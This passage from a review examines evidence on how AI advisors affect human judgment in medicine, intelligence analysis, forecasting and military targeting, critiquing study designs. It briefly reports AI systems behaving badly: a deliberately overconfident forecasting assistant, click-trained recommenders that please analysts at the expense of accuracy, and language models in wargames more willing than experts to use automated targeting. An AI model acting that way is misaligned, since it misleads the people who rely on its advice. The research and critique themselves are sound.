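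Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, used a car navigation task to study automation failure. People made the decisions manually, shared them with an expert system, or left them entirely to it. When the system failed, people who had left the decisions entirely to it took longer to decide for themselves than people who had worked manually. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others, but understood less of what those facts meant. Keeping people partly in control reduced the problem. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing of information was the most likely cause, which would mean that telling people to watch the screen is not enough.

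*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments on such trade-offs. More automation improved performance on routine work and, less consistently, reduced workload, but it worsened situational awareness and performance when the automation failed. These problems were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. For our doctor, that is roughly the step from "pulse rising, pressure falling, pattern consistent with bleeding" to "call surgeon". The results are a reason for concern about AI advisors, but a hospital can't use them to predict how large the loss would be, because the experiments covered many kinds of automation and an advisor still leaves the final choice to a person.

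Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary on military AI, relays a stronger claim by the philosopher John Zerilli and co-workers, that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. This can be true only up to a point, because users can't miss more errors than the program makes. Suppose a program is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch four out of five errors, so that 2% of cases end in an uncaught error. A program that is wrong in only 2% of cases can't leave more uncaught errors than that, even if nobody checks it. It could still be more dangerous if its errors were much more serious, or if its users could no longer cope when it stopped working.

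Understanding a situation can be harder still with several advisors. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded five aircraft in a naval game. One AI recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many for attack. Players made a decision every minute, with 30 seconds to enter it, and each decision affected the rest of the game. After a poor result, they often failed to identify the decisions that had caused it. They tended to blame one of the advisors and change choices that had little to do with the failure. Every player had both advisors, so the experiment can't show how much of the confusion came from the AI and how much from the delay between decisions and their results.

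### Whether unaided skill declines over months

If AI regularly does part of a job, people may also lose the skill to do that part themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools draw boxes around possible growths on the video. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

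*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021, with the AI on for some days and off for others. It compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before AI was introduced with those from roughly the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were very experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of their unaided examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

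The study also shows that the measured benefit of AI depends on which unaided examinations it is compared with. With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, which was 2.9 points better than in unaided examinations from the same period but 3.1 points worse than in unaided examinations before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because doctors in those trials may already have become worse at working without it. The 3.1-point loss is less certain than the six-point drop in unaided detection, since chance could explain it after adjustment for differences between patients.

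A before-and-after comparison without a control group leaves other explanations open. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have inspected each bowel less carefully, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

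The drop was also uneven. Judging by the published counts, the five women among the 19 endoscopists accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections, although nothing suggests that women would lose skills faster. With so few doctors, circumstances particular to a few of them could have strongly affected the result. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

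Some critics accept the drop but dispute what it means. In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which people practise one part of a task less and put more effort into others. For example, an endoscopist might search less for small growths and concentrate on exposing every fold of the bowel. The critics consider this harmful only if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading. They therefore recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of doctors' performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

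Two later studies did not find the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and co-workers, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the rooms had AI, so doctors alternated between working with and without it, much as in Poland. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, and unaided detection did not decline. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that some of the AI's developers were on the research team.

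The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that, in the Japanese data, doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. However, endoscopists seldom overlook an invasive cancer, so a difference that large could also mean that the two groups of patients differed in ways the matching did not account for.

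The other study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no evidence that this group's gain lasted.

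Pedersen and colleagues offer one possible explanation for why their result differs from the Polish one. They tested doctors after the AI was permanently gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A doctor who is used to the boxes may search less actively on a day without them, and recover once she knows they aren't coming back. This would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without the AI, and their detection did not decline. In the Norwegian study, the less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary progress over nearly two years could have hidden some loss.

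On this evidence, experienced doctors probably don't suffer a large, lasting loss of skill after a few months with AI. The Polish figure is not a reliable estimate of how much skill others would lose, but it is still a good reason to measure unaided performance. A modest loss would matter little wherever the AI is always on and works well. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI improved detection regardless of the endoscopist's skill in a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The loss would matter when the system was down or when a patient had a kind of growth that the AI tends to miss.

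### Telling overload, disengagement and anchoring apart

An observer who sees only the final decisions may not be able to tell these problems apart, because in each case the record may show that the program was wrong and the doctor did not correct it. The override rate doesn't distinguish them either. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue, and recommends also tracking how many alerts people get, how quickly they respond and why they override. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff said that poor alerts did not tire them because they had stopped relying on the alerts.

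The timing of errors and what the person knows when they occur are more informative. The signs below follow from how each problem works, but nobody has validated them as a checklist.

| What to look at | Overload | Disengagement | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| When errors increase | With many alerts per patient or several tasks at once | In quiet periods, after a long run of good advice | When the advice appears before the person has formed a view, even with plenty of time |
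| How the person handles advice | Responds within seconds, to good and bad advice alike | Accepts nearly all of it, with little checking | Examines the case, but mainly for signs that fit the advice |
| What the person can say about the case | Little about the patients she has not reached | The readings, but not what they mean or what comes next | Plenty of detail, interpreted to fit the advice |
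| Change that should reduce errors | Fewer alerts | Doing part of the analysis herself | Answering before seeing the advice |

The last row gives the best test, because the other signs can mislead. An overloaded doctor will usually do whatever takes the least effort, so she will dismiss an alert that closes with one click but will probably accept a prefilled order that only needs her signature. When she accepts such orders, her record will look like that of a colleague who has stopped following her patients. Halving the number of alerts for two weeks should help the overloaded doctor but would do little for that colleague.

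## Intelligence analysis

An intelligence analyst may never learn whether her judgment was right, whereas doctors can often find out later whether a shadow was cancer. Suppose an analyst's government asks whether a neighbouring country will test a missile within three months. She reads satellite reports, informants' accounts and newspapers, and answers that a test is likely. An AI advisor could find some of that material for her or give her a probability. Telling whether the advisor made her judgment worse requires a way to score her judgment.

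### Why these judgments are hard to score

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) asked soldiers studying intelligence to answer on NATO's five-step scale, which runs from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". "Likely" covers 60% to 90% and is compatible with either outcome, so a single missile test, or the lack of one, proves very little about whether that answer was right.

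Researchers therefore average scores over many forecasts, often using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose the chance of a missile test really is 70%. An analyst who says 70% scores 0.09 if the test happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.21. If an advisor persuades her to say 90%, she scores 0.01 or 0.81, for an expected score of 0.25. The advice has made her forecast worse, but the inflated forecast still gets the better score whenever the test happens, which is 70% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the loss would require about 165 independent questions like this one, each answered with and without the advice.

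An analyst who follows one country could need years to collect that many outcomes. Some outcomes are never known, for example when nobody establishes who ordered an attack. The forecast can also change the outcome, as when her government warns the neighbour and the neighbour calls off the test.

An intelligence analyst's sources may also lie, a problem radiologists don't have with chest scans. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that AI can check information by comparing sources, since several reports of the same event add credibility. This works only if the reports are independent. If ten newspapers repeat one planted story, a summary that cites all ten makes it look well confirmed. An analyst who trusts that summary counts the same evidence repeatedly, much as the radiologists counted shared evidence twice.

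Analysts also state how confident they are in the evidence behind a probability. The NATO guidance that Nitzl and colleagues reproduce reserves "low" confidence for fragmentary information or sources of doubtful reliability. Outcomes can't show whether a confidence level was right. If a polished summary leads an analyst to raise her confidence from "low" to "moderate" without adding any evidence, her Brier score stays the same, but a minister may take a bigger risk because of her report.

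Partly for these reasons, agencies also judge how analysts reach their conclusions. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) describes the US standards, which grew out of the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. They require analysts to describe the credibility of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. These demands are sensible, but an analyst can meet all of them and still be wrong. Meeting them therefore doesn't show that an AI tool improved the analyst's judgment.

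### Analysts who received a number

Researchers can avoid the scoring problem by choosing a task with a known answer. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) asked 75 imagery analysts to count the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images. Two specialists had already counted the cars and discussed their disagreements. Participants also saw a count that supposedly came from an AI system, but Hood had drawn it at random from a range centred on the correct number.

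About half of the analysts saw only the count. The others saw a table of statistics for six models, with an estimate from each, and instructions for finding the model that fitted best. In the sample table, the six estimates ranged from 4 to 26 cars.

Only 47 analysts finished. Errors averaged 6.06 for those who saw the bare number and 3.94 for those who saw the table, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). But the two groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the AI. On average, answers were 6.01 away from the AI's number in the bare-number group and 5.01 away in the table group.

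The reason the table helped is unclear. Its statistics were invented, so analysts could not use them to tell how far off a particular count was. Perhaps the spread between the six estimates led analysts to check the image more carefully. Dropout may also have contributed, since 42% of the analysts with the table quit, compared with 32% of the others. If the less careful analysts quit, those who remained would look better than the original group. The result is weak evidence that explanations help in general, because a table of fit statistics explains nothing about the cars in the picture.

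Like Qazi's trial of physicians, the experiment can't show harm, because everyone saw the AI's advice.

In a second experiment, 124 current and former staff of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted the language errors in short texts. Half could choose between the bare number and the table, and Hood assigned a format to the rest. The table below shows how far, on average, their counts were from the correct number.

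| Format of the AI's advice | Assigned by Hood | Chosen by the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | 4.83 | 3.35 |
| Table of model statistics | 3.04 | 3.46 |

Only the people assigned the bare number did clearly worse than the rest. Hood concludes that letting people choose the format may matter more than making the advice more explainable. That could be right, but 55 of the 62 people with a choice finished the task, compared with 28 of the 62 without one, and the 4.83 figure comes from just 14 people. The experiment understates the benefit of choosing if those who finished without a choice were unusually patient, and overstates it if they were the ones who rushed through.

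The monograph also appears to contain a copying error. Its main text gives average errors of 3.90 with the bare number and 3.30 with the table, then gives the same two figures as people's ratings of how much they had relied on the AI. An appendix lists them as the ratings, so they probably aren't average errors. The figures in the table above come from a separate appendix on accuracy.

People who could choose the format rated their reliance on the AI at 4.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.08 for people who couldn't, but the first group's answers were no closer to the AI's number than the second group's. An agency that surveyed its analysts about how much they depend on an advisor could easily get the wrong answer.

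Hood also tested the effect of switching between words such as "likely" and percentages such as "75%", as intelligence analysts do. In one experiment, 157 online participants decided which films to produce, with recommendations from an AI. For some, the AI used words in the practice round and percentages in the real one, or the reverse. Participants whom Hood had led to feel inexpert accepted an average of 4.52 recommendations after a switch and 3.85 without one, while the switch made little difference to those who felt expert. The experiment defined the right answer as what most other people had chosen, so it can't show whether accepting more advice would improve an analyst's judgment.

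### Analysts who received help with the evidence

Nitzl and colleagues tested a different kind of advisor, using 50 news articles. The topic was the chemical attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed at least 86 people. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, while Syria, Russia and Iran said ordinary bombs had hit a rebel store of poison gas. About a third of the articles were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest had nothing to do with it, although all of them contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas".

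The 30 participants had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions and had to cite a source for each answer. They then had five minutes to judge how probable various statements were, such as that the gas was only sarin. The researchers later excluded one participant for technical reasons. Of the remaining 29, 14 had an AI tool that answered typed questions with references to the source text, shortened each article, and labelled names, places and dates. The other 15 had a keyword search and saw the first words of each paragraph.

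Nitzl and colleagues report that people scored an average of 18.2 points with the AI and 11.5 without it. People using the AI also gave probabilities closer to those of seven experienced analysts, with an average deviation of 0.85 compared with 1.04 for people without it. Because the experiment included a group without AI, these results are evidence that the tool helped.

However, the experts' answers also defined what counted as correct. This is reasonable for a question such as who controlled the town, but less so for how Syria would respond to the American air strike that followed, since experts can agree and still be wrong. The experts took nearly four hours on average, so the AI helped the students partly by making up for a very tight deadline. One of the researchers also works for Aleph Alpha, the AI company that helped build the tool.

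The gains were clearest on questions with short factual answers. On questions that called for an argument, such as what evidence pointed to poison gas, the differences were not statistically significant. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as information becomes more complex and ambiguous. But the AI group scored higher on all three sets of argument questions, and the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

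Two of the questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike, when none had. The AI search answered both wrongly because it always found some passage that seemed relevant. The group with AI still scored higher on 20 of the 21 questions. Judging by the order of the questions, the exception was not one of the trick questions, so the tool's wrong answers did not lower its users' scores below those of the group without it. Users may have noticed that the cited passages didn't support the answers, or they may not have used the search for those questions.

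### Does it matter whether the AI supplies evidence or a conclusion?

These experiments can't establish that AI's benefit to analysts depends on whether it finds evidence or gives them an answer. They used different tasks and different people, and only Nitzl's team had a group without AI. The German tool also did both, since its search answered questions directly.

There is still good reason to expect a difference, because an analyst can check a passage against its source but can't do this with a bare count or probability. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance report which says that a suspected spy ran red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. An AI tool might summarise this by saying that he drove "evasively". An analyst who has the original facts can ask whether he was shaking off a tail or was lost. McMahon therefore wants AI tools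 to quote their sources exactly and to keep facts apart from interpretation. He derives these requirements from the US standards, and doesn't test whether they improve judgment.

When Nitzl and colleagues had a language model write summaries in its own words, it added information from its training that was not in the article. Their final version mostly deletes parts of the article's sentences, which is clumsier but keeps the analyst closer to the original text.

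Evidence can also mislead if the AI leaves some of it out. If a search tool returns eight articles that blame the Syrian air force and misses two that don't, every passage the analyst checks will be genuine, but her view of the evidence will be one-sided. Source links don't help with this error of omission because they lead only to articles the tool has shown. To learn which kind of help is safer, researchers could give analysts the same case with evidence only, a conclusion only, both or neither. They would need to seed errors in the conclusions and gaps in the evidence.

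### Forecasters with machine forecasts

Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem of late feedback by using questions whose answers become clear within weeks or months. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, studied an eight-month tournament on political and economic events. All forecasters saw charts of past data, and some also saw a statistical model's prediction. The researchers estimated the weight of advice, here meaning how far forecasters moved from their own belief towards the model's prediction.

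They did not ask people for their beliefs before showing them the prediction, so they estimated those beliefs from the group that saw no predictions. On average, people gave the machine's prediction a weight of only 0.14, so someone who believed an event had a 40% chance and saw a machine prediction of 80% would end up at about 46%.

Giving the machine so little weight limits both how much good advice helps forecasters and how much bad advice hurts them. If the machine is as accurate as the person and their errors are independent, a weight of 0.14 cuts the person's average squared error by 24%, whereas weighting the two equally would halve it. With independent errors, advice at a weight of 0.14 does harm only if the machine's average squared error is more than 13 times the person's.

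This arithmetic holds only if people give the machine the same weight every time, and the forecasters didn't. Abeliuk and colleagues found that forecasters tended to favour predictions that fitted what they already believed, and that only the best forecasters trusted the models when the models could be expected to do well. A person who listens mainly to advice she agrees with gets little correction from it and may become more certain than she should be.

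Machine predictions could also keep people from improving their forecasts. In one question, forecasters predicted the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar on a given day. Those who saw a machine prediction and those who didn't started with similar forecasts. As the day approached, the forecasters without the prediction moved towards the correct answer, while those who had seen it stayed closer to the machine's figure. This is only one example, chosen by the researchers to illustrate their method, but it is what anchoring would look like in a forecast that people update over time.

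Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested the effect of a deliberately poor AI advisor. They asked 991 online participants to predict six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. Some participants had an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, and told to follow the habits of very accurate forecasters. Others had the same model, told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before. When the researchers put the six questions to the assistants directly, the good one was off by between 4% and 55%, and the poor one by between 13% and 471%.

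Both assistants seemed to help. On a scale that makes the six questions comparable, the average error was 0.68 with the good assistant, 0.64 with the poor one and 0.89 in the control group. The question about Bitcoin's computing power strongly influenced this result. When the researchers left it out, the errors were 0.40, 0.47 and 0.67, so people with the good assistant did best, but those with the poor one still did better than the control group.

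Such bad advice could help because most people have no idea how much computing power the Bitcoin network uses, and an assistant that is wrong by half still puts them in the right range. Some participants' unaided guesses were probably far off, since average errors on some questions differed between groups by up to a factor of a thousand before the researchers trimmed extreme values in all groups. An analyst who has followed one country for ten years already knows the right range, so an advisor has to be much more accurate than this to improve her forecasts.

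Schoenegger and colleagues departed from their original plan by removing the largest and smallest 5% of errors in every group. This keeps a few absurd answers from dominating the averages, but it may also remove the disastrous forecasts that bad advice occasionally causes, which would make harm harder to detect. The control group also had a chatbot, an older model instructed not to make forecasts. The experiment therefore shows that people did better with the newer assistants than with a weak one, but not how they would have done without AI.

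Machine advice may also make forecasts less accurate at agencies that combine many analysts' estimates, because averaging helps less if everyone leans towards the same number. In Abeliuk and colleagues' tournament, the variance between forecasts fell from 0.073 to 0.052 when people saw machine predictions. Schoenegger and colleagues examined whether this kind of convergence made combined forecasts less accurate and found no consistent evidence that it did.

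### Fluent text and feedback loops

Two further concerns about AI in intelligence work are based on argument rather than measurement. An analyst may give a language model's fluent, confident explanation more weight than the evidence justifies, and if she copies its reasoning into her report, her readers can't tell which parts came from the model. A model that helps frame the question can also narrow the answers she considers, most likely to the conventional ones. Agencies encourage dissent to prevent this narrowing.

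The argument is plausible, and Nitzl and colleagues' experiment offers only slight evidence against it. Participants with AI were no more confident in their evidence than those without AI, even though they did better. But most of the text they read was shortened from the articles, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of fluent machine-written analysis. A better test would give analysts the same evidence and conclusion as either polished prose or rough notes, and compare how much weight they put on them.

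The second concern is systems that recommend what to read. Stray (2023), in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, argues that recommender systems that learn from clicks will bring to intelligence analysis the biases researchers have studied in news and social media. Suppose an analyst covering a neighbouring country has equal numbers of reports on its missiles and its navy, and is 1.5 times as likely to open a report on missiles as one on the navy. If the system chooses each day's reports in proportion to the previous day's clicks, missiles will make up 60% of what she sees after one day, 77% after three and 88% after five, even if nothing in the country has changed.

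Stray argues that the loop will also affect what agencies collect. An analyst who sees mostly missile reports will ask for more satellite images of missile sites, and the new images will lead to still more missile reports. He compares this to Paul Pillar's account of the lead-up to the Iraq war, in which policymakers kept urging agencies to investigate the same few topics, and the volume of resulting reports made those topics seem a bigger part of the problem than they were.

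Clicks are a poor signal here because they record what caught an analyst's attention, which may not be what improved her judgment. Stray proposes asking people to rate the analytic quality of the system's recommendations and training the system on those ratings. This would help only if the raters can recognise a useful report that contradicts their beliefs. An agency could check for the feedback loop more directly by having a few analysts work from a random sample of incoming reports and comparing the threats they identify with those their colleagues find through the recommender.

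## Military targeting and wargames

A targeting officer uses intelligence reports to decide whether to strike a particular building or vehicle, often within hours. One part of that decision, whether the target is what the reports describe, has a right answer. But the decision also depends on law, strategy and how many civilians may die, and researchers may have no correct answer to score those judgments against.

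AI advisors now contribute to such decisions. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how that unit should attack. Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate that Maven let 20 people in one US Army corps match a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war.

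### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested AI advice on a question with a right answer. In May 2025, 236 US Army cadets at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Cadets had seven or ten seconds per picture and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

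They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians in an earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had designed the task and given it to 9,000 adults in nine countries for that survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

The main results cover only the easier pictures that came with AI advice. The harder pictures completely hid one of the clues, so nobody could check the advice.

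| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, among trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are low partly because they are shares of all these trials, including those in which the AI was right. The last row counts only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between participants, such as age and trust in AI.

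The rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians understate how often people took bad advice, because they include people who had already given the wrong answer and so could not switch to it. In practice trials, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If both groups did as well in the main test as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer about 11% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, and civilians about 35%. These are rough estimates, since the practice pictures had no time limit and nothing hidden.

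The civilians' practice score was barely better than a coin toss. A person who is guessing has little to lose by following advice, so some of what Kahn and colleagues count as automation bias may have been a sensible choice that turned out badly. But the gap between cadets and civilians remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The figures for right advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. They say they analyzed only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals of 516 and 1,592 closely match the number of all easier trials with AI advice. If the analysis included all of those trials, it counted a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer as having rejected the AI's correct advice.

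The cadets' numbers support this reading. The AI was right in about half of their trials, or 258. If all 229 apparent rejections were real, the cadets turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, they already had the right answer in most of those 229 trials. At 77% accuracy, that would account for about 199 of them and leave only about 30 real rejections.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets resist wrong advice, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. They argue that the three-year gap matters little, because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology and the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is fair, but willingness to follow an AI could still have changed. By 2025, many students had seen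 a chatbot confidently give a wrong answer, which few had in 2022. The cadets were also volunteers from one American institution, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the civilians.

The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference, because background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. In the full survey of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn had found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make some soldiers too trusting, but the survey can't show that it would, because it compared different people and did not train anyone.

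Cadets switched about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. They switched nearly twice as often for a source described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing. Favoring the tested source could not help them here, because the researchers had made both equally accurate, but it would be useful with a real system whose test record reflected its accuracy.

The experiment could not measure errors of omission. Participants who received no recommendation had no chance to change their answers, and nobody had to notice something the AI had failed to flag.

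### Israeli personnel approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of an AI system that helps select military targets. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion.

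Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI. More detailed information eliminated the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

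In these accounts, the experiments measure willingness to approve a strike. Unless the researchers also establish which strikes were justified, readers can't tell whether the lower approval for AI-recommended strikes was a mistake, and so whether it was algorithm aversion in the sense used here. The experiments show a preference for human sources, which may have been reasonable.

An unbiased officer could show the same preference. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. These figures are old and concern a different system, but suppose the officer believes her own sources are about this accurate. If hitting a wrong target is as bad as missing a right one, she should approve a strike whenever the target is more likely genuine than not, so an identification from either source is enough.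 If hitting a wrong target is three times as bad, she should require a probability of more than 75%, so only the human analyst's identification is enough. She would then appear averse to the algorithm only when a mistake would be especially harmful, which resembles the pattern in the experiments.

The effect of explanations is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose more detail raises approval of AI-recommended strikes from 50 in 100 to 65. This is an improvement if the 15 additional targets are genuine, but a disaster if they are schools with outdated labels. The researchers could test whether explanations improve judgment by adding details that sometimes contradict the recommendation and checking whether approval falls when they do.

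The experiments also compared AI advice with advice from human analysts, rather than with no advice. This baseline is sensible because targeting officers normally rely on analysts. If the decisions had known right answers, the same design could show whether officers decide worse when an AI replaces those analysts.

In a real campaign, officers may also approve targets too quickly to judge them. Press reports described operators in Gaza taking as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli system that searches for suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about speed were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, retraining the operators would have made little difference, because the operators were applying a rule their commanders had set.

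An advisor can also increase the number of decisions. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If 2% of the 100 are mistakes, an army that strikes them all hits two wrong targets a year. If the AI system halves the error rate to 1% and the army strikes all 50 targets each day, it hits more than 180 wrong targets a year. Each decision is more likely to be correct, so a test that scores decisions one at a time would count the advisor as an improvement.

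The pace also limits how carefully people can check each target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran, with Maven's help. If 20 people each worked 12 hours to review 1,000 targets, they would have about 14 minutes per target. The actual number of reviewers may have been quite different, and they may have checked many of the targets long before the war.

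### Wargames

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players decide what to do as a crisis develops. AI can play one or more sides, help plan or run the game, or advise the human players. Most published research is about AI that plays, so it shows what advice a model might give but not what people would do with that advice.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a wargame played by 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players advise the US president as a US carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learn that the weapon has misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and they recommend a response. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate teams playing the same game, but the models never advised the experts.

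The models often made choices similar to the experts', though the newer models did so less. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched the teams on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than the experts to use the new weapon for automated targeting.

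The president's instructions told players to protect American lives first, then to limit damage to the ships, and also to avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often with these instructions than without them, perhaps because avoiding escalation came last. An officer who asked such a model for advice could easily assume that mentioning escalation would make it more cautious.

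The game is designed to have no best action, so a difference between a model and the experts doesn't show which of them was wrong. The experts are a useful reference because an officer would want to know if her advisor often departed from what experienced people recommend, but 48 teams of experts could share a blind spot.

A model's advice also depends on its setup. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had the small model Mistral-7B play eight countries over 14 simulated days. They scored each action, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score was 6.37 with the original settings. It fell to 3.33 when they nearly eliminated randomness in the model's output, and to 2.76 when they instead told the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting.

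Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because simple changes reduce escalation so much. But the same result is a reason for caution about opaque advisors. A general who sees only "recommend a naval blockade" can't tell whether the model would have recommended talks if a contractor had added one sentence to its instructions. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims. A country that surrendered immediately would get a low escalation score, so a lower score does not always mean better advice.

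The models in both studies are now old, and current ones may behave differently. Testing newer models would still not show how people respond to the advice. If a model recommends an attack in 30% of crises, its aggressiveness does little damage when officers reject every such recommendation, but more than its average score suggests when they accept the attacks and ignore the proposals for talks.

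AI can affect human judgment less directly when it helps run a wargame. In Elbaum and Panter's simulation, a language model also updated the state of the world after each day's moves. If human officers played in such a world and the model always made the adversary back down after a show of force, they might wrongly expect the same in a real crisis and act on that belief. A test would have to compare them with officers trained under a human umpire, using problems new to both groups.

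AI can also help with planning. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. She could evaluate each option on its merits and still choose badly if the model left out the best one.

Wargames can directly measure the harm from AI advice only when some human teams receive it and others don't, and very few such comparisons have been made public. The naval game with two AI advisors, described in the section on overload, had human players, but all of them received advice. Wargames therefore can't yet be used to estimate how often AI advice makes commanders decide worse.

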